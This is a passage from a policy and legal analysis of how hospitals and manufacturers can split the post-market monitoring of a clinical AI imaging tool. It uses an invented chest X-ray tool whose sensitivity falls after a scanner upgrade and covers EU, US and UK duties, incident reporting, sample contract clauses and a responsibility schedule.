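The duty to monitor is only as strong as the manufacturer's instructions. If they require only a monthly check that the software is running, a hospital could comply without ever measuring sensitivity. The duty on input data is more helpful for the invented hospital, because it controls the scanner that produces the images. If the instructions list the scanner software versions on which the manufacturer tested the tool, an upgrade to an unlisted version should prompt a check.

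The duty to suspend could conflict with good care, because the better first response to a loss of sensitivity is usually to keep using the flags and read the other X-rays sooner. A hospital could argue that this change makes the tool's risk acceptable, so the duty to suspend does not apply. This reading seems reasonable, but the article does not mention alternatives to suspension.

### When the AI Act's duties start

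Hospitals do not yet have to follow Article 26 for medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one of them, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

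Hospitals and manufacturers already have one duty, in force since February 2025, to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems. The 2026 changes clarified that they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

The start dates for the manufacturer's duties under the Act are harder to work out. Article 72 requires a plan for monitoring the system after sale, and Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents. Both belong to a chapter that has applied since 2 August 2026, but they cover only high-risk systems. The provision that makes medical devices high-risk does not apply until August 2028, so these two duties probably do not apply to medical devices until then. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027.

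Article 73 of the AI Act will add little to the reporting of missed diagnoses. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives deadlines of 15, ten and two days, much like those in device law, and limits reports on medical devices to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination. The manufacturer would therefore report a missed collapsed lung only under the Medical Device Regulation. It is unclear whether the same limit applies to the hospital's duty to inform the authorities under Article 26.

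Many tools already on sale may never come under these rules. If a manufacturer sold the first unit of a model before August 2028, the Act will cover that model only if its design changes significantly after that date. This exemption applies to deployers as well as manufacturers, and to units sold later. Systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. Whether a public hospital counts as a public authority may depend on national law.

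A hospital that buys the invented tool in 2027 could therefore use it for years without any duty under Article 26. If the manufacturer retrained the model on images from the new scanner in 2029, the change might be significant enough to make the whole Act apply, including the requirement for a new assessment. The exemption could therefore discourage manufacturers from updating an ageing model when the hospital needs them to.

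The final text of the Omnibus keeps AI medical devices under both device law and the AI Act, as Taylor Wessing explains. Industry groups had wanted device law to be the only route, and the European Parliament had proposed this. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit certain AI Act duties where device law already gives equal protection, and the Commission must adopt these limits by 2 August 2027. The limits can cover Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which fall mostly on manufacturers. They cannot cover the hospital's duties under Article 26.

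The December 2025 proposal to revise device law could remove the EU's only detailed set of duties for hospitals before it takes effect. According to Taylor Wessing, the proposal would make the device rules the main framework and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent. The Act already exempts a list of products from almost all of its provisions, including Article 26, which contains the hospital duties. The EU would lose these duties if medical devices moved to that list and the revised device law added no equivalent.

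### Gaps in the European rules

Shojaei and colleagues compared the post-market duties in the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act by sorting them into ten groups. The two laws overlapped almost evenly in two groups, planning the surveillance system and investigating serious incidents. Five groups came mainly from the Medical Device Regulation, including trend reports, which have no counterpart in the AI Act. The other three came mainly from the AI Act and cover logs, human oversight and requirements for the technology, such as suitable input data. These three groups contain most of the hospital's own duties, so hospitals have very few duties under EU-wide rules until the AI Act duties take effect in August 2028.

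The analysis was based on legal texts and used no hospital data. It also left out national law, so it makes the gap look somewhat wider than it is in countries such as Germany. Still, it identifies a problem with the term "human oversight", which could mean checking each result or checking that the system works properly. At the hypothetical hospital, radiologists read every X-ray eventually, which satisfies the first meaning. They could do this for years without noticing that sensitivity had fallen to 80%, because detecting the drop requires an audit.

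For the prostate system, Shojaei and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the scans the AI has ruled out. Staff would also use the radiologists' existing software to record each result, whether anyone overrode it and a brief reason. The researchers want regulators to specify the minimum checks, the threshold for escalating a problem and the split of work between hospital and manufacturer, which neither law does.

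The European Society of Radiology had similar concerns and agreed on 12 recommendations, which Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*. Two experts drafted 13 statements, and 14 panellists voted on them in two rounds. A statement passed if at least 75% agreed with it. Eight passed in the first round and four more after revision.

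Several recommendations would give hospitals information that the law does not. The panel wants manufacturers to provide a platform that shows hospitals a device's performance from the first day of use. It would also show the device's original accuracy with its margin of error, so users could spot a decline. Hospitals could ask for combined results from other sites, and the manufacturer would present a review every six to 12 months. By contrast, the legally required safety report can be two years old and goes to the certifying body.

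The panel also wants each hospital or department to collect the data, preferably with a partly automated system and dedicated staff, because voluntary reports from individual doctors are unreliable. The recommendations are sensible, but they are the opinions of members of the society's committees and have no legal force. Cuocolo and colleagues cite a survey in which only 29% of people using AI devices considered themselves familiar with the device regulation and post-market surveillance. New duties will achieve little if most of the people who must carry them out don't know about them.

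The six-month minimum for keeping logs is long enough for the invented hospital, which needs 35 days of X-rays for an audit, but too short for a mammography tool, because some of the cancers the tool misses may appear only years later. Hospitals using such tools should keep their logs until they know the patients' true diagnoses.

The Omnibus also allows hospitals to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect harmful bias. Under this provision, hospitals may not share the data and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. A hospital that found a device missed a larger share of cases in one ethnic group could not use this provision to send those patients' records to the manufacturer, which would need them to repair the model.

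### United States

American manufacturers work under three main sets of federal rules. The first, 21 CFR Part 820, covers the quality system. Since 2 February 2026 it has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for device manufacturers. Under these rules, a manufacturer must gather feedback after sale, investigate complaints that a device may have failed to meet its specifications, and correct the causes. It does not have to measure the device's sensitivity at its customers' hospitals. The FDA can order a surveillance study for some higher-risk devices, but does not routinely do so for imaging software.

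Under Part 803, a manufacturer must report to the FDA within 30 calendar days if it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. The manufacturer has five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. A malfunction includes a failure to meet performance specifications, so a tool sold as 90% sensitive that finds only 80% of collapsed lungs could count as malfunctioning.

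Under Part 806, a manufacturer that corrects or removes devices already in use to reduce a health risk must tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting. If it decides that a correction does not need a report, it must keep a record of its reasons.

Part 803 also contains the hospital's main federal duty, which is to report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to. The hospital must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer within the same period, or to the FDA if it does not know who made the device. A hospital that has filed any reports must also send the FDA an annual summary by 1 January. Hospitals may report malfunctions but do not have to. The invented hospital could therefore find that sensitivity had dropped to 80% and have no federal duty to tell anyone, as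 long as it knew of no death or serious injury.

No general federal rule requires hospitals to monitor the accuracy of AI devices. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, requires hospitals to run a quality programme and keep equipment safe, but its conditions do not mention drift. Since May 2025, a federal anti-discrimination rule has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that support care decisions and use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule would probably not cover the invented tool, which uses only the X-ray.

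*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the FDA reviews devices before sale, while other federal agencies deal with health records, Medicare payment, privacy and misleading claims. No single body is responsible for an AI tool from development through to daily use. The paper's review of 22 studies identified weak post-market surveillance as one of four main gaps. The studies varied widely, and the team registered its protocol only after extracting the data, but the legal position supports this finding.

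State laws have so far dealt mostly with disclosure and human review:

- In Texas, a law in force since September 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates. Another, in force since January 2026, requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care.
- Since January 2025, California has required a disclaimer on clinical messages to patients written by generative AI, unless a licensed clinician has reviewed them.
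- Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI went further, with yearly impact assessments by deployers. But it exempted many healthcare uses in which a clinician has to act on the AI's recommendation, and in 2025 the legislature postponed it.

Conteh and colleagues call these laws a patchwork. None of them requires a hospital to check whether its chest X-ray tool still detects collapsed lungs.

Accreditation may prove more important. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI use with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group. It recommends that hospitals keep monitoring quality after deployment and report AI safety events confidentially. A hospital can ignore the guidance without losing its accreditation. If the Joint Commission made monitoring a condition of accreditation, the requirement would work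 almost like a law, because Medicare accepts the commission's accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets most of its conditions for participation.

### United Kingdom

New surveillance regulations, in force in Great Britain since 16 June 2025, require manufacturers to have a surveillance plan, look for trends and write periodic reports. Manufacturers must normally report serious incidents within 15 days, but within 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration in health and within two for a serious public health threat. These deadlines match the EU's. Northern Ireland follows the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

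These regulations apply to manufacturers. Hospitals and clinicians can report problems to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, and larger NHS organisations in England have a medical device safety officer who is meant to encourage this. The Care Quality Commission enforces general rules that require hospitals in England to make sure that their equipment is safe and that staff use it safely. These rules do not specify how to test an AI tool.

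Two clinical safety standards for health software used by the NHS come closest to dividing the work in writing. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Both parties must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing risk. Both must also keep a hazard log of what could go wrong, how likely and serious it is, and what reduces the risk. Before the software goes into use, each party must summarise its evidence in a safety case report.

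The hospital builds on the manufacturer's work. In the invented example, the manufacturer could record missed collapsed lungs as a hazard and state which scanners it had tested the tool on. The hospital would then add its own risks, such as long weekend waits for unflagged X-rays. When planning the scanner upgrade, it would have to reconsider the hazard log, and could add an audit of 69 collapsed lungs as a control.

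A hospital that followed DCB0160 well would therefore have a good chance of catching the fault. But the standards prescribe a process and do not set a minimum sensitivity, an audit size or a deadline for telling the manufacturer. A hospital could complete the paperwork by writing that radiologists read every image, without measuring the tool's performance. The software inventory that radiation rules have required since October 2024 also records only which version is in use, not how well that version works.

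### Duties and deadlines

The table lists the main duties that bear on a fall in performance.

| Duty | Party | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **European Union** | | |
| Report a serious incident | Manufacturer | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration; 2 for a public health threat |
| Update the periodic safety report | Manufacturer | Every year for Classes IIb and III; every two years for Class IIa |
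| Report a field safety corrective action | Manufacturer | Before the action, unless it is urgent |
| Monitor the system and keep its logs | Hospital | From 2 August 2028; logs for at least six months |
| Suspend use and report a suspected risk | Hospital | Without undue delay, from 2 August 2028 |
| **United States** | | |
| Report a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
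| Report a correction or removal that reduces a health risk | Manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer | Hospital | 10 working days |
| Report a serious injury to the manufacturer | Hospital | 10 working days |
| **Great Britain** | | |
| Report a serious incident | Manufacturer | Same as in the EU |
| Keep a safety case and hazard log under DCB0129 (NHS software) | Manufacturer | Before release, then updated after changes |
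| Keep a safety case and hazard log under DCB0160 (NHS software) | Hospital | Before use, then updated after changes |
| Keep the inventory of imaging software | Hospital | Continuously, since October 2024 |

### Does incident reporting work for AI?

Most of these deadlines depend on someone noticing an incident. This works reasonably well when an infusion pump delivers ten times the right dose, because there is an obvious event, a patient and a device to examine. It works less well when accuracy falls gradually, because staff cannot tell which missed cases the fault caused.

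Even a death may not lead to a report. Suppose an AI tool fails to flag a patient's X-ray, and the patient dies during the three days it waits to be read. In the United States, the hospital would have to report the death if it suspected that the tool had contributed. But a missed flag leaves nothing in the patient's notes to arouse suspicion. If the department was also busy, the staff may attribute the delay to that alone.

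The FDA's public database of adverse events suggests that very few such cases reach the regulator. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and linked 943 reports to 823 devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway. A few products accounted for most of the reports. These included a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, which are very different from software that reads images.

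Together, the 823 devices averaged 67 reports a year, while the hypothetical tool would miss 73 extra collapsed lungs a year at one hospital. The comparison is rough, because many of the devices were new and the yearly average hides recent growth. Still, it is hard to believe that so many devices caused so few reportable problems. Babic and colleagues also found that reports were often incomplete, and argued that the reporting system, designed for physical devices, has no good way to record problems typical of AI, such as a mismatch between the patients in the training data and those in the hospital.

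Even when a report exists, it may not show whether the AI was at fault. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports on devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI, while 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. A device that uses AI can also fail because of a cable or a screen, so a count of reports gives little information about the model.

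Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analysed 266 safety events involving 25 machine-learning devices. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. Mistakes in how people used the device made up only 7% of the problems but were about four times as likely to harm a patient as faults in the device itself. Data problems and user mistakes both arise in the hospital, where the manufacturer has the least information.

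A more recent count found more reports. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (Reuters, 2026) identified at least 1,401 from 2021 to October 2025 on devices from the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Like the other studies, this one cannot give a failure rate, because the database does not record how often each device was used.

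The low numbers are therefore little reassurance about drift. Incident reports can reveal sudden failures and unusual errors, but a fall in sensitivity shows up only when someone compares many results with the correct answers. European trend reports come closer to such a comparison, but they depend on hospitals noticing missed cases and reporting them.

A hospital can make the existing reporting channels more useful by reporting the pattern instead of isolated cases. The hypothetical hospital could file one report stating that the tool missed 14 of 70 collapsed lungs after the scanner upgrade, when seven misses were expected. The report would also give the date of the upgrade and the versions of the tool and the scanner software. The manufacturer could then check other hospitals with the same scanner, which it could not do with 14 separate reports of a missed collapsed lung.

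## How can the division be written into an agreement?

The law leaves much of the hospital's monitoring unassigned, but the hospital and manufacturer can assign it in their contract. In September 2026 Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the government, recommended that sales contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers set out both parties' risk controls and regulatory commitments, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The panel did not want frontline staff "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The recommendations in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) are not binding, and a cross-government response is to follow.

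A hospital that wants to act on the recommendation now can start with the supplier questions in the Royal College of Radiologists' guide. These cover how the manufacturer watches for drift, whether it gives users performance reports, how it investigates errors that customers report, and whether it retests the tool when new scanners or image-processing software arrive. A separate set for platform companies includes who produces the surveillance data when several suppliers are involved.

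The manufacturer's answers help a hospital choose a tool, but answers given in a sales meeting are hard to enforce. The hospital can ask for them in writing and attach them to the contract as commitments. For example, the manufacturer of the invented chest X-ray tool might commit to retesting it with every new version of the scanner software. If the manufacturer says it doesn't do this, the hospital knows before signing that it will have to do the testing.

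The indented passages below are sample wording for the invented hospital. A lawyer would need to adapt them to local law.

### Performance, logs and scores

Epstein Becker Green, an American law firm, advises hospitals in its *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* to ask for specific measures instead of a broad guarantee of accuracy. At the invented hospital, a guarantee of 94% accuracy would still have been met after the scanner upgrade, even though the number of missed collapsed lungs doubled. *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026), a study done with lawyers, recommends error measures that correspond to concrete harms. The hospital should make them a condition of the contract and revise them during the trial period if doctors see harms that the measures leave out. For this tool, the main harm is a collapsed lung that waits in the queue, so the measure should be sensitivity.

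A clause that promises 90% sensitivity also needs to allow for chance. In an audit of 70 collapsed lungs, a tool with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% would miss eight or more, and so score below 90%, about 40% of the time. A sensible manufacturer would not accept terms that a sound tool breaches so often. If the tool instead fails the audit at 12 or more misses, one with a true sensitivity of 90% fails about 4% of audits, and one whose sensitivity has fallen to 80% fails about 77%.

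> The tool must find at least 90% of collapsed lungs on X-rays from the scanners in Annex 1. The parties will treat it as below that level if it misses 12 or more of 70 consecutive cases that a radiologist has confirmed.

The list of scanners is fair to the manufacturer, which cannot vouch for equipment it has never tested. But the promise then lapses when the hospital upgrades a scanner, which is when the hospital needs it most, so the contract also has to cover changes of equipment.

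Developers often hold the system logs and performance data that a hospital would need to explain a failure, according to the lawyer quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance*.

The raw scores are valuable too. Under the bell-curve assumption, the scanner upgrade lowered the scores of patients with a collapsed lung by 0.44 standard deviations. An average of all 100 daily scores would hardly move, because only two of them belong to such patients. But the hospital could compare the average score of its confirmed cases with the average from the shadow phase. With the error rates used for the audit, it would need:

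n = ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ 0.44)² ≈ 32

That is 16 days of cases, compared with 35 days for counting misses.

> For every X-ray, the manufacturer will give the hospital the score, the flag, the software version and the time of the result, in a file that the hospital can download within 24 hours.

### Updates, equipment changes and response times

A hospital must know about an update before it can check the effects, as in the lung-nodule case. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, a 2026 paper on the governance of clinical AI, recommends that contracts require notice of material changes and access to version histories. A notice period is useful only if the hospital can test the release before it goes live. A test on archived X-rays takes about a day, so 30 days' notice is ample. The hospital should also receive notice of changes the manufacturer makes under an approved change control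 plan.

> The manufacturer will give 30 days' notice of each release, describe the changes and supply a test copy. The hospital may stay on the old release for up to 90 days while it tests the new one. The manufacturer may install an urgent safety or security fix at once if it tells the hospital the same day.

Notice has to run in the other direction as well, so that the manufacturer learns about a new scanner.

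> The hospital will give 30 days' notice of any change to a scanner or its software. Within ten working days, the manufacturer will state in writing whether it has tested the tool on the new version and send any results.

Software support contracts usually promise a quick response when a program stops running. The hypothetical tool never stopped running, so a report of its falling sensitivity could wait at a general help desk behind customers whose software had crashed. Reporting to a named safety contact avoids this delay and gives the hospital a dated record of when the manufacturer's legal reporting deadlines began.

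> The manufacturer will name a safety contact and a deputy. One of them will acknowledge a fault report within one working day and send a first written assessment within five.

### Suspension and investigation

A hospital that pays a yearly fee, or has promised a minimum number of scans, loses money when it switches the tool off. If the invented hospital had agreed to send 36,500 X-rays a year, a six-week suspension would leave it 4,200 short. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* therefore recommends contractual rights to pause, restrict or disable a tool, to return to an earlier version where feasible, and to end the contract if the conditions for safe use no longer hold.

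The manufacturer can fairly object that a hospital might use this right to get out of paying. One compromise is to let the hospital stop using the device at any time, but end the fee only when one of the agreed triggers has been met.

> The hospital may suspend the tool for some or all patients at any time without the manufacturer's consent. If a trigger in the responsibility schedule has been met, no fee or minimum volume applies until the tool returns to service.

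During an investigation, the manufacturer needs the hospital's images and reports, and the hospital needs to know what the manufacturer has found. Without a clause on sharing this information, a privacy office may take weeks to approve the transfer, or the manufacturer may close the case without explaining the cause. The Royal College suggests asking whether the supplier helps customers report incidents to the MHRA, for example by providing the software version, device identifier and error logs. The National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) calls for analyses of the root causes of harmful errors "without fear of retaliation". It applies this to development and early pilots, but the same protection makes sense for a hospital that reports a fault in a product already on sale.

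> Each party will keep the images, settings, scores and logs relevant to a suspected fault until the investigation closes. The hospital will send the data in Annex 2 within three working days. The manufacturer will report the cause, or what it has ruled out, within 20 working days of the fault report.

If a platform company holds some of the logs, it has to sign the clause too.

### Patient data, publication and exit

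A contract that gives the manufacturer broad rights over data may let it train unrelated products on the hospital's X-rays. A complete ban on using the data would stop it from repairing the tool. The contract therefore has to state the purposes for which the manufacturer may use the data. *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026), from the American law firm Morgan Lewis, recommends limits on training with patient data and terms for its deletion or return.

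The data also have commercial value. Two of the radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed thought it fair to compensate hospitals for monitoring, for instance with a discount or paid research time. A discount for audited cases would also give the hospital a reason to keep auditing.

> The manufacturer may use the hospital's images and reports to monitor, investigate and repair this tool. Any other use, including training other products, needs the hospital's written consent. The manufacturer will delete the data on request unless the law requires it to keep them.

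A confidentiality clause that covers performance results may prevent the invented hospital from telling another hospital with the same scanner that the tool missed 14 of 70 collapsed lungs, even if neither party intended this. The Royal College wants departments to share audit findings across NHS networks, which they can do only if their contracts allow it. A short comment period lets the manufacturer correct factual errors in a publication, but it should not delay a safety warning.

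> The hospital may share its audit results with regulators, with other users of the tool and in publications. The manufacturer has 14 days to comment on a draft publication, but the hospital may issue safety warnings without waiting.

Exit terms matter because a supplier may be taken over or fail. Most AI suppliers are small or medium-sized firms, which are more vulnerable to both, and short-term funding means that several of a firm's contracts can end at once, according to a workshop of NHS buyers, suppliers, clinicians and regulators summarised in *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation* (Evans, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025). A different problem is that contracts that renew automatically can leave a hospital little freedom to reconsider its supplier, as the law firm Buchalter (2026) points out.

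> The contract does not renew automatically. When it ends, the manufacturer will hand over all logs in a readable format within 30 days. The manufacturer will give six months' notice before withdrawing the tool. Any company that takes over the product takes over these duties.

A contract cannot make a bankrupt company give six months' notice, so a hospital worried about this can ask for a copy of the logs every month instead of waiting until the contract ends.

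### Models that hospitals can copy

The most complete public template is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document with no official status. The clauses are for public bodies that buy from outside suppliers, but private organisations can also use them, according to the law firm Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*.

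Several of the clauses would help the hypothetical hospital. The supplier must test the system against measures and thresholds it defined in advance, and must do so in the buyer's setting if the buyer asks. It may use the buyer's data only to perform the contract, unless an annex allows more, and must destroy the data on request. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, and may publish the conclusions. The buyer pays for the audit, but does not have to pay for the supplier's time if the audit finds that the supplier breached its obligations.

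Other parts are too loose for this purpose. The annex for the required level of accuracy is blank, so the buyer has to decide the figure and how to allow for chance variation. Real-time access to logs is optional, and without it the supplier hands over the logs it holds when the contract ends. The supplier must correct a fault "immediately", but the clauses set no response times. They also don't require advance notice of ordinary updates or provide fee relief during a suspension. Almost all the duties fall on the supplier, so a hospital that signed the clauses unchanged would still have no written plan for its own monitoring.

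Another template is the *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) from the Society for Computers and Law, a British association of technology lawyers. The clauses cover both the deployer's and the provider's obligations, with an optional short form for the provider. They predate the 2026 postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules, so a hospital would need to check the dates.

The AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, components and services, but not between the provider and the hospital. Under Article 25(4), the agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs from the supplier (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*). Most suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt. The Act leaves the details of this help largely open, as the Brussels think tank CERRE explains in *Information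 Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026). The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms, but these would also be for providers and their suppliers.

Article 25(4) still matters to hospitals. If the manufacturer of the invented tool had built it on another company's image model, the manufacturer might need that company's help to find the cause of a fault. The hospital could ask the manufacturer to confirm that it has an agreement with that company under Article 25(4).

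IEC 80001, an international standard for medical devices on hospital networks, offers a better pattern for dividing tasks. In 2010 it introduced the "responsibility agreement", in which the hospital, the device makers and the network suppliers record who manages the risks, what technical information each supplier must provide and who does what after an adverse event. The standard deals with the network, so it doesn't cover sensitivity, but a single document for all the suppliers suits an AI tool that runs on another company's platform.

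In the United States, the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry group that works with the government on security, published a model cybersecurity contract for medical devices in 2022. The contract covers security failures, which do not include a fall in a device's sensitivity. The council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) deals specifically with AI suppliers. Its controls include post-deployment monitoring and the ability to audit the model, and it notes that hospitals often cannot see which subcontractors and open-source components a product relies on.

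Besides monitoring, the guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommends that hospitals set up a governance committee and test each tool on local patients. It leaves many details to each organisation, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), so it establishes the need for an agreement but does not provide one.

| Model | Parties | Main content | What the invented hospital would have to add |
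| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission clauses | Public buyer and supplier | Testing, logs, audits, data use | Accuracy figure, notice of updates, response times, its own tasks |
| SCL clauses | Provider and deployer | Both parties' AI Act duties | Clinical measures and triggers |
| Article 25(4) | Manufacturer and its suppliers | Information and technical access | All terms between manufacturer and hospital |
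| IEC 80001 agreement | Hospital, device makers and network suppliers | Risks on a shared network | Performance of the model |
| US cybersecurity contract | Hospital and device maker | Security | Performance of the model |
| Joint Commission guidance | Hospital | Governance, local testing, monitoring | The manufacturer's duties |

### What hospitals actually sign

Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of signed hospital AI contracts, which are usually confidential. The evidence is mostly the impressions of lawyers and trade journalists. Epstein Becker Green notes in its checklist that few agreements have proper monitoring requirements. Medical Economics' *Before you sign* (2026) reports that broad disclaimers by suppliers are standard and that many doctors' practices sign without clear answers about errors or exit. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro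 fertilization*, a review of AI in fertility clinics, lists undefined duties to monitor drift and unenforceable performance guarantees among the common faults. These accounts agree, but lawyers tend to see the contracts that cause trouble, so the typical contract may be better.

The best evidence on how hospitals reach these agreements comes from *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025), a study of a £21 million programme to bring these tools to 66 NHS trusts in 12 regional networks in England. The researchers interviewed staff and suppliers and read 166 documents, including specifications and risk assessments, but did not analyse the terms of the signed contracts.

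The programme expected the networks to have contracts by November 2023, but the three that the team studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. The networks had no authority to sign for their trusts, so some named a lead trust whose contract the others adopted, while in other networks each trust signed its own. Some selection panel members did not feel confident enough about AI to tell the bids apart, and several found the suppliers' documents too long or too technical. Such panels are unlikely to have negotiated how many missed cases should count as a breach.

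### A responsibility schedule for the invented hospital

The responsibility schedule is the part of the contract that lists who does each task, by when and with what data. The schedule below starts from two numbers that the hospital can measure.

The first is the weekly flag count. The hospital takes 700 X-rays a week, and a tool that is working properly flags about 47 of them. By chance alone, the count would fall outside 27 to 67 less than once in five years. The second is the number of missed cases in an audit of 70 confirmed collapsed lungs, with the limit of 12. The hospital runs this audit every three months and after any change to the tool or a scanner. A tool that is working properly would set off a false alarm in about one in 23 audits, or about once every six years if the audits are quarterly.

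The "AI lead" in the table is the named person whom the Royal College wants each department to make responsible for monitoring.

| Trigger | Who acts | By when | With what data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hospital plans a change to a scanner or its software | The AI lead tells the manufacturer | 30 days before the change | Scanner model, old and new software versions, date |
| The manufacturer receives this notice | The safety contact states whether the manufacturer has tested the new version | 10 working days | Test results for that version, if any |
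| A scanner version that the manufacturer has not tested goes into use | The hospital reads all unflagged X-rays from that scanner the same day and starts an audit | First day of use | All X-rays and reports from that scanner |
| The tool returns fewer than 98 results for every 100 X-rays in a day | Hospital IT and the platform company trace the missing images | Same day | Routing records |
| Fewer than 27 or more than 67 flags in a week | The AI lead reviews that week's flagged X-rays and tells the manufacturer | 2 working days | Flags, scores, scanner and software versions |
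| 12 or more misses among 70 confirmed collapsed lungs | The AI lead tells the manufacturer. The senior radiologist decides whether to suspend the tool | Next working day | Number of cases and misses, by scanner and version |
| The manufacturer receives a fault report | The safety contact acknowledges it, then sends a first assessment | 1 working day, then 5 | The hospital's report, and scores from other hospitals with the same scanner |
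| An investigation opens | The hospital sends the case files. The manufacturer reports the cause or what it has ruled out | 3 working days for the hospital, 20 for the manufacturer | Images, reports, scores and logs for the 70 cases |
| The fault may have caused serious harm | Each party makes the reports that the law requires of it | Legal deadlines | Software version, dates, number of cases and harm |
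| The manufacturer supplies a corrected version | The hospital tests it before returning to normal | 5 working days | 83 collapsed lungs that the manufacturer has not seen, with no more than 10 misses |

The last row applies the return-to-service test, and the limit of 10 misses roughly keeps that test's error rates.

The audits also depend on reports that the tool has not influenced. In the NHS programme, staff were to look at the AI result only after they had made their own assessment. The schedule should include the same rule, though radiologists can still get a hint of the result when a flagged X-ray moves to the top of their list.

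### The scanner upgrade under this schedule

Thirty days before the upgrade, the AI lead tells the manufacturer the scanner model and the new software version. Two weeks later, the manufacturer replies that it has not tested the tool on that version. The hospital could postpone the upgrade but goes ahead.

**On the day of the upgrade**, radiologists start reading all the unflagged X-rays the same day. The tool's sensitivity has fallen to 80%, but nobody knows it yet. The weekly flag count drops from about 47 to about 45, well within its range, so that trigger does not fire. The same-day reading protects the 14 people whose collapsed lungs the tool misses in the first 35 days.

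On day 35 the audit reaches 70 confirmed cases, of which the tool has missed 14, over the limit of 12. The next day the AI lead tells the manufacturer. The senior radiologist keeps the tool on because its flags are still useful and the other X-rays no longer wait. If day 36 is a Monday, the first assessment is due by the following Monday, day 43. By then the manufacturer has run the images through its own copy of the tool and got the same scores as the hospital, so it can rule out a fault in the installation.

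**By day 51**, the manufacturer must report the fault to the authorities in the EU or Great Britain if it counts as a serious incident. The hospital's dated notice shows when the 15-day reporting period began.

**On day 64** the manufacturer's report on the cause is due. It shows that scores for collapsed lungs dropped on the date of the upgrade, and that two other hospitals with the same scanner software had the same drop. The approved change control plan rules out lowering the threshold because that would add false flags, so the manufacturer decides to retrain the model.

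The contract cannot fix a date for the retrained version, because a regulator or certifying body may have to approve it. The contract can require a plan with expected dates and a monthly update. Suppose the new version arrives on day 150. The hospital sent the manufacturer only the first 70 cases, so it can use about 230 later ones for a fair test. It runs a random 83 of them through the new version. The tool misses eight, and the department goes back to its usual reading order.

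If the hospital had received the tool's scores from the start, it could have compared the average score of confirmed cases after 16 days and sent its first notice almost three weeks earlier.

### What a contract cannot do

A contract can divide the work but cannot transfer legal duties. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) explains that parties may allocate tasks, information rights and remedies, but cannot choose a status under the Act that contradicts the facts. The same is true of device law. If the invented contract made the hospital responsible for all incident reports, the manufacturer would still break the law by missing its 15-day deadline. A US hospital likewise cannot pass on its own duty to report deaths.

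Under the AI Act, a company that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system normally becomes the provider, but the Act appears to let a contract allocate the obligations differently.

However, the parties can agree to do more than the law requires. A contract signed in 2027 could include, from the first day, monitoring duties like those the AI Act postpones until August 2028.

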